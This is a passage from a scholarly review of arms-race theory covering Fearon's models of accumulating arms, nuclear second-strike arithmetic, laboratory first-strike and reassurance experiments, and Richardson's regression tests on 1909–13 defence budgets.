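Retaliation can also make it harder to learn what a rival wants. According to *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a state that strictly reciprocates both cooperation and hostility gives greedy rivals a strong reason to behave well, which makes their good behaviour weaker evidence of their aims. Close inspection and certain punishment can sustain an arms treaty for decades without either side learning what the other would do if the treaty lapsed.

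Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, also find that reassurance works only when signaling has a moderate cost. In their model, successive generations of two groups meet, each with an unreliable private memory of the last encounter. At a moderate cost, peaceful members of the older generation sometimes send a signal, but only after an encounter that alarmed them. These signals can prevent unnecessary wars, though they can also entrench a stalemate once violence has begun.

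A government might not need signals if it could read its rival's private papers. Jervis cites a historian's view that the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet. But if the tsar had known that the British were reading them, he could have written them to deceive, so they would have proved nothing about his intentions. Spies avoid this problem as long as they stay secret. Some Soviet spies had good access to American thinking during and after the Second World War, and Jervis suggests that both countries may have benefited if the spies convinced Moscow that American motives were defensive.

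## Models in which weapons accumulate and can be used

Even if a government cannot tell what its rival wants, it can ask whether the rival would win if it attacked. The answer depends on the weapons each side already has, which most of the games so far leave out. In a one-shot game, a state decides only once whether to build. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it decides every period, but the payoffs ignore the missiles it built earlier, and a state that falls behind always survives to retaliate. In 2011, Fearon found it surprising that, after so many years of work on arms races, no model let states choose whether to build in successive periods, keep what they had built and attack if they wished, so he wrote one that did.

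### Building until a sudden lead is useless

In Fearon's model, two states start with no weapons. In each period, both decide at the same time whether to build one unit of arms, then each sees what the other did and decides whether to attack. Units never wear out. An attacker wins if it has at least r times as many units as the defender, and loses if it has fewer, so a high r means defence has the advantage. (Fearon calls this ratio m, but the payoff table already uses m for the value of a lead.) The winner takes over the loser and the game ends.

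The danger for each state is a breakout, a build-up by the other that it notices too late to match. If both have a units and only one builds, the ratio between their arsenals becomes (a + 1)/a. A breakout fails if this ratio is less than r, that is, if a is greater than 1/(r − 1). In equilibrium both states build in every period until they reach the smallest whole number of units above 1/(r − 1), then stop, and neither attacks.

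| Ratio an attacker needs (r) | 1/(r − 1) | Units each state builds | Ratio if one then builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 1.09 |

The race ends because one more unit matters less when both sides already have many. It lasts longer as r gets closer to 1. At r = 1.01, each state has to build 101 units before the race ends. At r = 1, any lead is enough to win, so both states build in every period and neither ever gets the chance to attack.

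A unit is the number of weapons a state can build before its rival sees them and responds, so inspection directly reduces the number of weapons. If r is 1.5 and each state can build 100 missiles before its rival responds, each will stop at 300. If inspectors halve the time a rival takes to respond, each state can build only 50 missiles in that time and will stop at 150.

In this model, each state builds because it correctly expects the other to attack if it doesn't, so both must value something that conquest would bring, though perhaps only slightly. If a unit of weapons costs half of one period's income and the discount factor is 0.9, Fearon's condition implies that a state will build to guarantee victory if controlling the loser is worth more than about 6 percent of its own income per period. If control is worth less than that to both states, neither builds.

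Treaties can do less here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two patient states could agree to build nothing and punish any cheating later. A state that has lost its independence in a war cannot punish anyone, so no promise to stay below the stopping point will hold. Fearon thinks that arms control might help states reveal their aims or agree on inspection. If weapons are costly to maintain, it might also help them reduce their arsenals together after the stopping point has fallen.

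The prospect of a long arms race can cause a war. In a second version of the model, more arms improve the odds of victory without guaranteeing it. In one of Fearon's examples, the odds are proportional to the two arsenals, and both states build three units and stop. Peace then gives each state an average of about 0.865 of a full period's income, slightly more than the 0.86 it would expect from building one unit and fighting at even odds. If the weapons are more decisive, so that the odds depend on the squares of the arsenals, each state would have to build six units to keep the peace. That lowers the value of peace to about 0.77, so they fight at once. Two states that already had four units each would build the last two and stay at peace.

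### When only one side wants conquest

Fearon also considers a greedy state facing a security seeker that would gain nothing from attacking. The greedy state would not spend money on weapons if it were certain that the security seeker would build them, and the security seeker would not spend money on them if it were certain that the greedy state would not build. In equilibrium, therefore, each builds with some probability rather than with certainty. Fearon doubts that leaders actually randomise, and interprets these probabilities as uncertainty about what a particular leadership will decide.

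The security seeker usually ends up with more weapons. In Fearon's first worked example, the race ends about 99 percent of the time with the security seeker holding one unit and the greedy state holding none, and the chance of war is about 0.2 percent. An outsider who took the larger arsenal as a sign of aggression would nearly always mistake the security seeker for the greedy state. The risk of war rises if the race continues. In another example, it is half a percent at the first stage, but 46 percent if both states have built one unit.

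Doubt about a rival's motives can also make security seekers build, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, but here they stop once both sides have enough weapons. Suppose each state has one unit and does not know whether the other is greedy. If a unit again costs half a period's income, the discount factor is 0.85, and a state with twice its rival's arms has a two-thirds chance of victory, then a security seeker builds when it thinks there is more than about a 13 percent chance that its rival is greedy. Greedy states build too, so neither side learns anything from the other's build-up. Building stops when each state has two units, even if both are greedy.

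### How arming makes peace worth less

In the 2011 model, weapons cost nothing to keep. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) examines what happens when the cost of arming affects how much a state values peace. A state that spends heavily to deter an attack has less left for other things, so it has less to lose by starting a war.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each state has an income of 100 a year. A state that wins a war no longer needs arms, and a state that loses gets nothing. If the rival's territory is worth 50 a year, victory is worth 150 a year. A very patient state will attack if its chance of winning times 150 is greater than the income it has left each year after paying for arms.

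| Yearly spending on arms | Value of peace | Attacks if its chance of winning is above (territory worth 50) | Attacks if its chance of winning is above (territory worth nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 60% | 90% |
| 25 | 75 | 50% | 75% |
| 40 | 60 | 40% | 60% |

Suppose two states both value territory. If one raises its arms spending from 10 to 25, the chance of victory it needs before it will attack falls from 60 percent to slightly over 50 percent. To deter it, its rival must arm until the first state's odds are no better than even, and that expense makes the rival more willing to attack too. This can happen even when each state knows exactly what the other wants. The cost of arming can tempt even a state with no interest in territory to attack, because victory would let it stop buying weapons.

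States in the 2018 model also arm to get their way in disputes short of war. They can agree to limit that competition, but only within what Fearon calls the war constraint, because a state that cuts its arms too far invites an attack. The model explains how costly arming can persist between governments that understand each other perfectly, which the spiral model cannot do. But it explains sustained arming better than a race, because both states may settle at a high level of arms and stay there.

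Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extend this model and find that the peacetime burden rises as attack becomes easier. States are best off when defence is strong and worst off when attack is moderately easy, because deterrence is then expensive and wars are long. They do somewhat better when attack is very easy, because wars are short and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. That last result has little bearing on two states that can destroy each other's cities even in a short war.

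The order of moves matters too. In a 1993 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, states take turns choosing how much to spend on their forces, which do not accumulate. Each state knows what it must match, and peace can last unless the forces it requires cost so much that fighting is better. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli 2007), both states choose at the same time. If both were expected to match each other and stay at peace, either could save money by arming slightly less without becoming worth attacking. Lasting peace therefore breaks down when the costs of war fall in a middle range. States then vary their forces unpredictably among low levels that invite attack, intermediate levels that only deter, and high levels that they use to attack. In Fearon's 2011 model, states have no such temptation to arm less, because they cannot save anything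 by giving up weapons they have already built.

Jackson and Morelli find that peace lasts if war is so damaging that it is never worthwhile. Nuclear war may not always meet this condition, because the damage an attacker suffers depends on how many of the victim's weapons survive.

### Having enough left to retaliate

A state can deter an attack by convincing its rival that the attack will fail. *Grand strategy* (McCallion 2025) explains that a state can also threaten a punishment that would make even a successful attack not worth it. The states in Fearon's model rely on the prospect of failure, while nuclear states rely mostly on punishment. A nuclear state with half as many missiles as its rival may be safe if enough of its own missiles would survive an attack.

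Let f be the average number of a state's missiles that one rival missile can destroy, and D the number that must survive to deter an attack. A state facing M missiles then needs fM + D of its own. If f is 0.5 and D is 200, it needs 700 missiles to be safe from a rival with 1,000. If both states have the same number of missiles, each needs D/(1 − f), or 400.

Zagare and Kilgour's *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) describes a simplified version of a model by Brito and Intriligator, using a graph with one state's missiles on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The combinations at which both states have enough missiles to deter form a widening cone, the region of mutual deterrence. Nearer the origin, where both have few missiles, is a region in which each could attack first and suffer only a retaliation it could accept, so both have reason to strike before the other does. In the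 example, if neither would accept retaliation by more than 50 missiles, two equally armed states are in this region when each has fewer than 100.

Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, conclude that an arms race can lead to peace and disarmament can lead to war. In the example, two states become safer by building up from 80 missiles each to 500, and less safe by cutting back to 80. This result depends heavily on how many surviving missiles are needed to deter an attack. If 20 are enough, two equal states need only 40 each, and cutting from 500 to 80 is harmless. Anderton and Fogarty (1990), in *Consequential Damage and Nuclear Deterrence*, show that the boundaries also move when the model includes damage that builds up long after the war, and that applying the model requires evidence on how effective the weapons are.

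Zagare and Kilgour point out that the model assumes states have an incentive to attack. A state attacks whenever its losses would be low enough, so the model cannot explain why two states that want nothing from each other would fight when they have few weapons. The model also covers only deliberate attacks, but a larger arsenal that makes a planned war less likely might make an accidental one more likely.

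The requirement fM + D has the same form as Richardson's balance conditions, with f in place of k/a. The two states can stop at 400 missiles each if f is 0.5, but they need 1,000 each at 0.8 and 2,000 each at 0.9. If f reaches 1, no equal number is enough. Richardson could not say exactly what his constants measured, but here the weapons themselves determine the strength of the reaction. Even two governments with no hostile feelings would have to respond in the same way if each insisted on being able to retaliate.

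### Counting the survivors

Suppose a state keeps 1,000 missiles in silos, and each attacking warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attack with one warhead per silo would leave about 200 missiles. An attack with two per silo would leave about 40, because each missile would have a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, chance of surviving.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Survivors out of 1,000 | Silos needed to keep 200 |
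|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 25,000 |

The last column assumes that the attacker adds warheads to cover every new silo, so it has 10,000 warheads when the state has 5,000 silos. Against a fixed force of 2,000 warheads, the state would need only about 1,445 silos, because the attacker could hit only 555 of them twice. But the attacker could then buy 890 more warheads and reduce the survivors to 58. Each side would have a sensible reason for every step it took in this race, even if the state with the silos wanted only to deter an attack and its rival wanted only to limit the damage if war came.

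A state can also save missiles by launching them before the attack arrives. Brito and Intriligator include this in their 1974 model, where warheads take time to reach their targets and the attacker cannot be sure which silos are already empty. If the state launches half of its 1,000 missiles in time, about 20 of the other 500 survive even an attack with two warheads per silo, so about 520 escape destruction. This is much cheaper than building 4,000 silos, but the state must decide within minutes whether a warning is real.

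Hidden submarines avoid both the expense and the hurry. If a state has six submarines at sea with 16 missiles each, and the rival cannot find them, all 96 missiles survive whether the rival has 1,000 warheads or 10,000. In the formula, f is zero, so the state needs only D. The rival gains nothing by adding warheads, and the state has no reason to respond if the rival adds them.

This is why secure retaliation should end a nuclear arms race. As in Jervis's safest world, building more weapons is no longer worth the cost whatever the rival does, so neither state has to trust the other's intentions. But each must believe that its own forces will stay safe for as long as it would take to replace them, which can be well over a decade for a new class of submarine.

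### What can start the race again

New technology can undo this result even if the governments' goals stay the same. In Fearon's 2011 model, two states that stopped at three units because r was 1.5 would each have to build eight more if an invention reduced r to 1.1. Three developments could have a similar effect on nuclear forces.

A missile with multiple warheads can destroy several enemy missiles. Brito and Intriligator measure this effect by multiplying the chance that a warhead destroys a silo by the number of warheads on the missile inside. If that chance is 80 percent, each warhead used destroys an average of 0.8 enemy warheads when missiles carry one each, and 2.4 when they carry three. Suppose two states each have 1,000 three-warhead missiles. An attacker can aim two warheads at every enemy silo by firing 667 missiles, leaving itself with 333 and its victim with about 40. With single-warhead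 missiles, it would have to fire all 1,000 to destroy 800, and would have none left.

Greater accuracy raises the chance that a warhead destroys a silo. If that chance rises from 80 to 95 percent, an attack on 1,000 single-missile silos with one warhead each leaves 50 missiles instead of 200. With two warheads per silo, the higher accuracy leaves only two or three. The attacker needs no extra warheads to gain this advantage, so a treaty that limits only the number of warheads would not prevent it. Better sensors could similarly make submarines more vulnerable by making them easier to find.

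Missile defence is most useful to the side that strikes first. A defence that can stop 30 missiles makes almost no difference against a full attack by 1,000, but if its owner strikes first and leaves the other side with 40, only 10 can get through in retaliation. A rival may therefore respond to a fairly small defence by building many more missiles.

Zagare and Kilgour report that most theorists who believed in a stable nuclear balance opposed all three developments for these reasons, and also opposed deep cuts. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) associates a similar policy with people who think dangerous weapons cause wars. They would limit weapons that favour attack and allow those that favour defence, whereas people who blame the military establishment itself want to reduce all kinds of weapons.

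### Whether an advantage is worth having

Some scholars reject the idea that secure retaliation makes further competition pointless. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that improvements in accuracy and sensors are making nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy, so a state that keeps investing can gain an advantage. Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues that American leaders kept competing in the later Cold War because they thought that the nuclear balance could still shift and that a shift would matter politically.

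On this view, a government may want to reduce its rival's surviving missiles from 200 to 40 even if it would never start a war at either number. If war came anyway, 160 fewer missiles would hit its territory, and the prospect of less damage might also make its threats more believable in a crisis. The value of a lead, m, is then well above the cost of building, and the two states again face a prisoner's dilemma.

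The silo arithmetic supports part of this, since a fixed force can become vulnerable while its owner does nothing. But it also shows that the advantage lasts only if destroying the rival's weapons is cheaper than protecting them. A state that can hide a few more submarines, or is willing to launch on warning, can undo much of its rival's expensive work on accuracy. The case for seeking an advantage therefore seems strongest against a small or poor nuclear power and weakest against a large one. Seeking an advantage also gives a rival that fears for its surviving weapons more reason to build and to launch early, a danger that supporters tend to play down.

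The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research institute, disputes that last point. It rejects the claims that American nuclear and missile-defence programmes cause other countries to build, and that those countries would stop if the United States did. If it is right, k in Richardson's equations is close to zero for America's rivals, and American restraint would not slow their building. In January 2026 the institute (2026) published articles on how Congress could make it easier to put more warheads on existing missiles, and on the next steps in American homeland missile defence. A rival planner doing the silo arithmetic would find that extra American warheads reduce the number of the rival's missiles that survive an attack, and that better American defences reduce the number of surviving missiles that get through.

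## Laboratory experiments on arming and fear

Smith's identification problem, that quite different models predict the same arms data, is much less severe in a laboratory. The experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows whether the players face a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or something else. Unlike a historian of the Cold War, the experimenter can also change one feature of the game, such as whether players can see each other's weapons, and keep the rest the same. If the players are otherwise alike, a difference in behaviour probably comes from that change.

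An early design in Pilisuk's *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (1984) added two options to the prisoner's dilemma. Players could ask to inspect their opponent's armaments before moving, which the opponent could refuse, and they could launch a surprise attack. Some players used inspections to deceive, and some attacked out of fear even when the attack had virtually no chance of success. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by taking advantage of the other, so the frightened players may have correctly understood their opponent's incentives. Later experimenters used games without that gain.

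### Striking with nothing to gain

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) introduced the first-strike game, in which two players earn money over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and cannot strike back. The attacker earns nothing extra. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never strike.

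Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of their experiment to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. According to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), this fear led up to 80 percent of players to strike. Hostility fell considerably where players came to trust each other.

Other researchers found the same pattern in a similar game, in which the attacker loses a little and the victim loses more. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) reports that a possible threat was enough to make a significant share of players attack first, though neither side had any incentive to. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), with 176 participants, confirmed that fear rather than spite leads to attacks.

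Many of these players were right to be afraid, even though they were wrong about each other's malice. If most people strike because they expect a strike, expecting one is reasonable, whatever started the worry. Schelling could not derive this result from rational players who started with a small doubt, but it appears easily among real people, who may start with a larger doubt or simply be nervous.

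### A race that should not start

Abbink, Dong and Huang then let players buy weapons, in a study published in *The Economic Journal* in 2021. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery, could buy one rocket for AU$1 and could pay AU$1.50 to strike. In round 13 players could only strike, so rockets bought in round 12 could still affect the outcome.

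A strike by the player with more rockets ruined the other, who lost all earlier lottery earnings, received only a tenth of later ones and could no longer strike. A player who struck with fewer rockets ruined only themselves. If the two had equal numbers, a strike by either ruined both. The experimenters avoided military language, calling the rockets "tokens", and used a quiz to check that everyone understood the rules.

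If players care only about money, the only equilibrium has no rockets and no strikes. A strike in round 13 costs AU$1.50 and earns nothing, so nobody strikes then, and buying a rocket in round 12 is a waste. With no rockets to buy later, a strike in round 12 doesn't save any money either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

The players did not behave this way in any of the four versions. Since each rocket cost AU$1, the spending figures in the table also show the average number of rockets each player bought, out of a possible 12.

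| Version | Pairs with a strike | Spending per player, all pairs | Spending per player, pairs without a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: equal start, rockets visible | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 | AU$10.38 |
| Hidden: equal start, rockets invisible to the other player | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 | AU$7.96 |
| Unequal: one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 | AU$3.17 |
| Trade: unequal start, with bargaining over extra money | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 | AU$3.63 |

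In 12 baseline pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, so neither fell behind and neither struck. Fearon's 2011 model predicts this when any lead is enough to win, though these players, unlike the states in his model, had nothing to conquer. In each of the other 17 pairs, someone got ahead. Nine leaders struck as soon as they led by one rocket, and four more struck later.

In a survey afterwards, 82 percent of those who had bought rockets in the baseline and hidden versions gave security as the reason, and fewer than 5 percent said they had wanted to strike. People may describe their own motives flatteringly, but spending in the hidden version supports these answers. A rocket the other player cannot see does not deter by its presence, though it still protects its owner against a less well-armed attacker. Hiding the rockets left average spending almost unchanged, so Abbink and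 colleagues conclude that players armed mainly as insurance.

The strikes are harder to attribute to fear alone. A player who was ahead in round 2 and expected the race to continue could stay safe by paying AU$1.50 for a strike or AU$10 for rockets over the ten later rounds. Fearon's 2018 model includes the same incentive to strike. Three baseline players struck in round 13, when they had nothing left to protect or save, apparently out of spite.

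### Hidden arsenals, unequal arsenals and trade

Hiding the rockets cut the share of pairs with a strike from 45 to 10 percent. One of the three players who struck in this version admitted it was a mistake. In 16 pairs one player was ahead at some point, but neither player could know it, and all 16 pairs stayed at peace. Most players would not risk ruin by striking without knowing who was ahead.

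This seems to conflict with the models in which inspection makes both sides safer. The conflict probably comes from the rule that any lead is decisive, because a leader who can see the other side's arsenal then knows exactly when a strike is safe. If both sides could retaliate after any attack, the same information would be much less dangerous.

Secrecy also did not reduce arming overall. In the pairs that avoided a strike, players spent less when rockets were hidden (AU$7.96) than in the baseline, where rockets were visible (AU$10.38). But visible rockets let players who were ahead strike those who fell behind, so the baseline pairs that stayed peaceful were mostly those in which both players had kept up. Abbink and colleagues treat this comparison as only suggestive.

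An unequal start was the most dangerous condition. In nine pairs, the favoured player, who began with an extra half rocket, struck in the first round, before either player had bought anything that could work. In eight other pairs, the favoured player struck later. In the remaining four pairs with a strike, the favoured player neither struck nor bought a rocket in the first round, and the weaker player eventually overtook and ruined them.

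Pairs were more peaceful when the gap in rockets was large. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept at least one and a half rockets apart, while 15 of the 21 strikes came at a gap of half a rocket. This fits Chassang and Padro i Miquel's suggestion that a clear imbalance can keep the peace, but only loosely, because the nine first-round strikes necessarily came at a gap of half a rocket, before those pairs could move further apart.

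Whether an imbalance of power increases conflict can depend on how the two sides bargain. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, had players bargain under the threat of a fight. Unequal strength led to more fights when the players made their own demands, but made no difference when they responded to a mediator's proposal. If the imbalance is going to reverse, the stronger side may want to fight while it still has the advantage. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had a rising power make offers to a declining one, which could accept or fight. The odds of victory then shifted towards the rising power before a second round of bargaining. Declining powers fought less often when the shift was small, and when the rising power could commit itself in advance.

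In the trade version, players still had an unequal start but could also divide AU$7 in each round. Each named a share, and if the two demands were compatible after 60 seconds, both players received the shares they had named instead of their lottery winnings. They nearly always split the money equally. A strike ended this income for both attacker and victim, and the proportion of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 percent. Spending on rockets did not fall, apparently because players still thought they needed protection.

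Making weapons more destructive can reduce fighting. *The Costs of Conflict* describes an experiment in which players chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when the damage from a fight grew with the weapons players had bought than when it did not.

### Whether restraint reassures

In Kydd's reassurance game, states can show good intentions by taking a measured risk, which none of these players could do. Yoder and Haynes tested that game on 321 subjects at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. The payoffs had the same proportions as Kydd's and ranged from zero to one dollar in the second round.

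In each game, both players were told the chance that the other was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round counted 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as much as the second. After seeing what the other had done in the first round, each player guessed the other's type and said how confident they were. A correct guess earned 50 cents.

Refraining was a more reliable signal of peaceful intent when the first-round stakes were high, which is the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, greedy players often posed as peaceful, and security seekers made up less than 60 percent of those who refrained. At the highest stakes, security seekers made up nearly 85 percent, but far fewer of them risked refraining. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were intermediate.

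They still cooperated much less than the model predicts, even though Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen favourable conditions. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that both players in every pair of security seekers will refrain in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 percent. With high trust alone, it was 54 percent. With low trust, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. The experiment therefore gave little support to Kydd's claim that reassurance can work at any level of trust, though the narrow range of suitable stakes at low trust may be part of the reason.

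The figures for pairs overstate how suspicious individual players were. If each of two players refrains independently 73 percent of the time, both refrain only about 54 percent of the time. So many pairs can fail to cooperate even when most players are willing to.

Some of the suspicion cost players money. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, security seekers who refrained in the first round earned an average of $0.91, given how others actually played, while those who built earned $0.65. Across all the conditions in which refraining was the better choice, security seekers built 43 percent of the time. When those who built saw the other player refrain, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 points among those who had refrained. The builders also guessed the other player's type correctly less often, 65 percent of the time compared with 79 percent for those who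 refrained.

Risk aversion may explain part of this behaviour, but it cannot easily explain the worse guesses. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to a world without a government above states. This supports the older spiral model, in which misjudgement drives the race, more than it supports Kydd's version, in which states are rational.

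Pilisuk also had some subjects play against a programmed opponent that either matched their last move or made conciliatory moves. Both strategies were markedly effective in moving subjects towards disarmament, so patience may help. But a program keeps to its strategy however badly the other side behaves, and few governments could do that.

### What players do with talk

The most direct test of Baliga and Sjöström's game is in Khan's *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (2017). At the University of Birmingham, 160 participants each played once, choosing between "Option X" (building) and "Option Y" (refraining). Players gained 5 points for a lead and lost 11 for falling behind. One player in ten had a building cost of 3, which made building dominant, and four in ten had a cost of 5.1. The other half had a cost of 9 in one version of the game and 8 in the other. Khan chose 8 to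 satisfy the multiplier condition, under which doubt about the other player should lead every type to build.

In half of the groups, the two players could first type whatever they liked to each other for three minutes, as long as they did not identify themselves or make threats.

| Cost for the highest-cost half | Built without talk | Built after talk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 8 | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

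When players could not talk, lowering the cost from 9 to 8 made no statistically significant difference. Khan suggests that players may not have followed the chain of reasoning far enough. A simpler explanation may be that a player with a cost of 8 had practically no reason to prefer building. If the player expected both lower-cost types to build and the other high-cost players to refrain, the chance of meeting a builder was 50 percent. Building was then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 11 = 8 points, exactly what it cost. The experiment was therefore a weak test of the contagion.

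Talk had a very large effect, but players almost certainly did not use it the way the theory describes. In Baliga and Sjöström's arrangement, only the fairly tough types say "hawk", and both players build if their messages differ. With Khan's mix of types, mismatched messages alone would have led 48 percent of players to build. The arrangement would also not be an equilibrium with these payoffs, because a fairly tough player would do better to say "dove".

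The dominant types did not all behave as predicted either. Each group of 40 included four of them, yet only three players in the group built after talking, so at least one of the four gave up money by not building. Khan did not analyse what the players wrote, but the most likely explanation is that they promised each other not to build and most kept their word.

Khan also found that players who expected the other player to build were more likely to build, as should happen in a stag hunt. But the players reported their expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to justify their choices.

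Other experiments suggest that people give more weight to costless messages than simple theory implies. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, and about 80 percent told the truth about their private type. *Communication and Conflict Management* (2015) reports that most players who had been able to talk still avoided spending on conflict after they no longer could.

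In an experiment by Tingley and Walter (2011), defenders could send costless threats to possible challengers. The threats deterred challengers in the early rounds, but the defenders who made them became more eager to fight, which can make threats dangerous.

Messages from third parties have had mixed effects. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) found that a hawkish public message from an interested third party made players more hawkish and a dovish one made them less so, largely regardless of what the third party stood to gain. They think the message gave both players an obvious outcome to expect. Khan tested a third party's recommendation in a related game and found no statistically significant effect.

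### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes argue that policymakers, who have more experience of such situations, might follow Kydd's model more closely than students do. They also cite research in which undergraduates and military officers differed in their choices and their responses to uncertainty, though those subjects were given realistic scenarios instead of an abstract game. They still think that optimists about reassurance now have to show that the low rates of cooperation would not carry over to policymakers. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one experiment in which players risked less than a few dollars at a time.

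The Monash players earned an average of AU$31.50 for about an hour. A state that could lose its cities would probably build weapons on much weaker suspicion than a student who could lose AU$30, but its leaders would probably also find it much harder to order a first strike. The high strike rates in the laboratory are therefore poor evidence of how often nuclear powers would attack, and probably better evidence of how readily people buy protection they may not need.

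Governments also decide in groups. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, 2016) cite earlier findings that people become greedier when they belong to a group and more fearful when they face one. Both tendencies would make a race between governments worse than one between individuals. But more fear does not always lead to more attacks. In the first experiment of Song (*Preemptive Strikes or not*, 2023), people who faced a possible threat from another group felt intense fear, and also hope, but did not strike more often.

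Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with expert advisers might come closer to the equilibrium in which nobody arms. They add that even a slight doubt about whether the other side is rational could prevent this. Expert advice could also make arming more likely, since an adviser's job often includes thinking of ways the rival might attack.

The rules of the rocket game limit what it can show about mature nuclear arsenals. A player with 11 rockets is helpless against one with 12, who can strike without risk of retaliation. The superpowers may have feared something like this when their bombers and missiles were few and exposed, but the game has no equivalent of a hidden submarine. A version in which players could pay to protect a few rockets from any strike would test whether people stop buying more rockets once they are sure they can retaliate.

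## Statistical tests on military spending and warhead counts

Researchers cannot control the payoffs in real arms races, so they work from government records, mostly annual budgets and estimates of weapons. They usually test whether one state's arms rise in response to its rival's. Richardson ran the first such test himself, using data from the years before the First World War.

### Richardson's straight line

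Richardson treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and measured arms by defence budgets. The blocs were similar in size, so he assumed that they reacted equally strongly (k = l) and had the same fatigue (a = b). Adding his two equations together then gives a single equation for the combined budget, S:

dS/dt = (k − a)(S − S₀)

S₀ is a constant that depends on the grievances and the cooperation between the blocs. If the model is right, a graph of the yearly increase in the combined budget against the budget itself should be a straight line with slope k − a. Richardson published his graph in a letter to *Nature*, *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938). The table shows the totals, in millions of pounds, of the national budgets he used, as listed in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*.

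| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 31.4 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 34.0 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 40.7 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 51.3 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 44.4 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.73 a year and reaches zero growth at spending of about £195 million. Spending exceeded that level by £4 million in 1909, and the excess roughly doubled every year, to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson as saying he had been "incredulous about the marvelously good fit". He interpreted the £195 million as the amount of military spending that goodwill between the blocs could have offset. In his view, an excess of a few million pounds in 1909 was enough to start the race.

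The fit is less impressive than it looks, because a line with two fitted constants is being matched to only four points. The slope also gives only the difference between k and a. A slope of 0.73 would result if each bloc reacted to the other, but it would also result if neither did (k = 0) and each bloc's spending led it to spend more (a = −0.73), perhaps because arms firms with more orders had more influence.

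The gap between the blocs can help separate these cases. If the blocs reacted to each other, Richardson's equations imply that the gap should have settled quickly towards a fixed level. If each bloc's budget was growing independently, the gap should have widened faster and faster. It widened by £2.6 million, £6.7 million and £10.6 million in the first three years, which looks like independent growth. Then Germany raised its budget by 40 percent in 1913 and the gap narrowed by £6.9 million, which looks more like a reaction. Overall, the gap does not follow a line, although the combined budget follows one almost perfectly.

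### From the equations to a regression

To test the model on other data, researchers turn each equation into a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others. With t for the year, the regression for the first state is

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = g − a·xₜ₋₁ + k·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

This is Richardson's equation in yearly steps, with an error term, e, for everything the model leaves out. Researchers choose the values of g, a and k that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

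A reaction would appear as a positive k that is large compared with its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance. By convention, researchers treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero.

Researchers first have to choose a measure for x and y. They often use military spending, but Smith points out that it measures a state's inputs rather than its resulting military strength. Two countries can spend the same amount and get very different forces.

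Comparing budgets also requires a common currency. Suppose, as an invented example, that Pakistan spends 100 billion rupees in each of two years, and the rupee falls from 50 to 60 to the dollar. Its spending in dollars drops from $2 billion to $1.67 billion, even though it bought as much as before. If India's currency falls in the same year, both countries will seem to have cut military spending at the same time.

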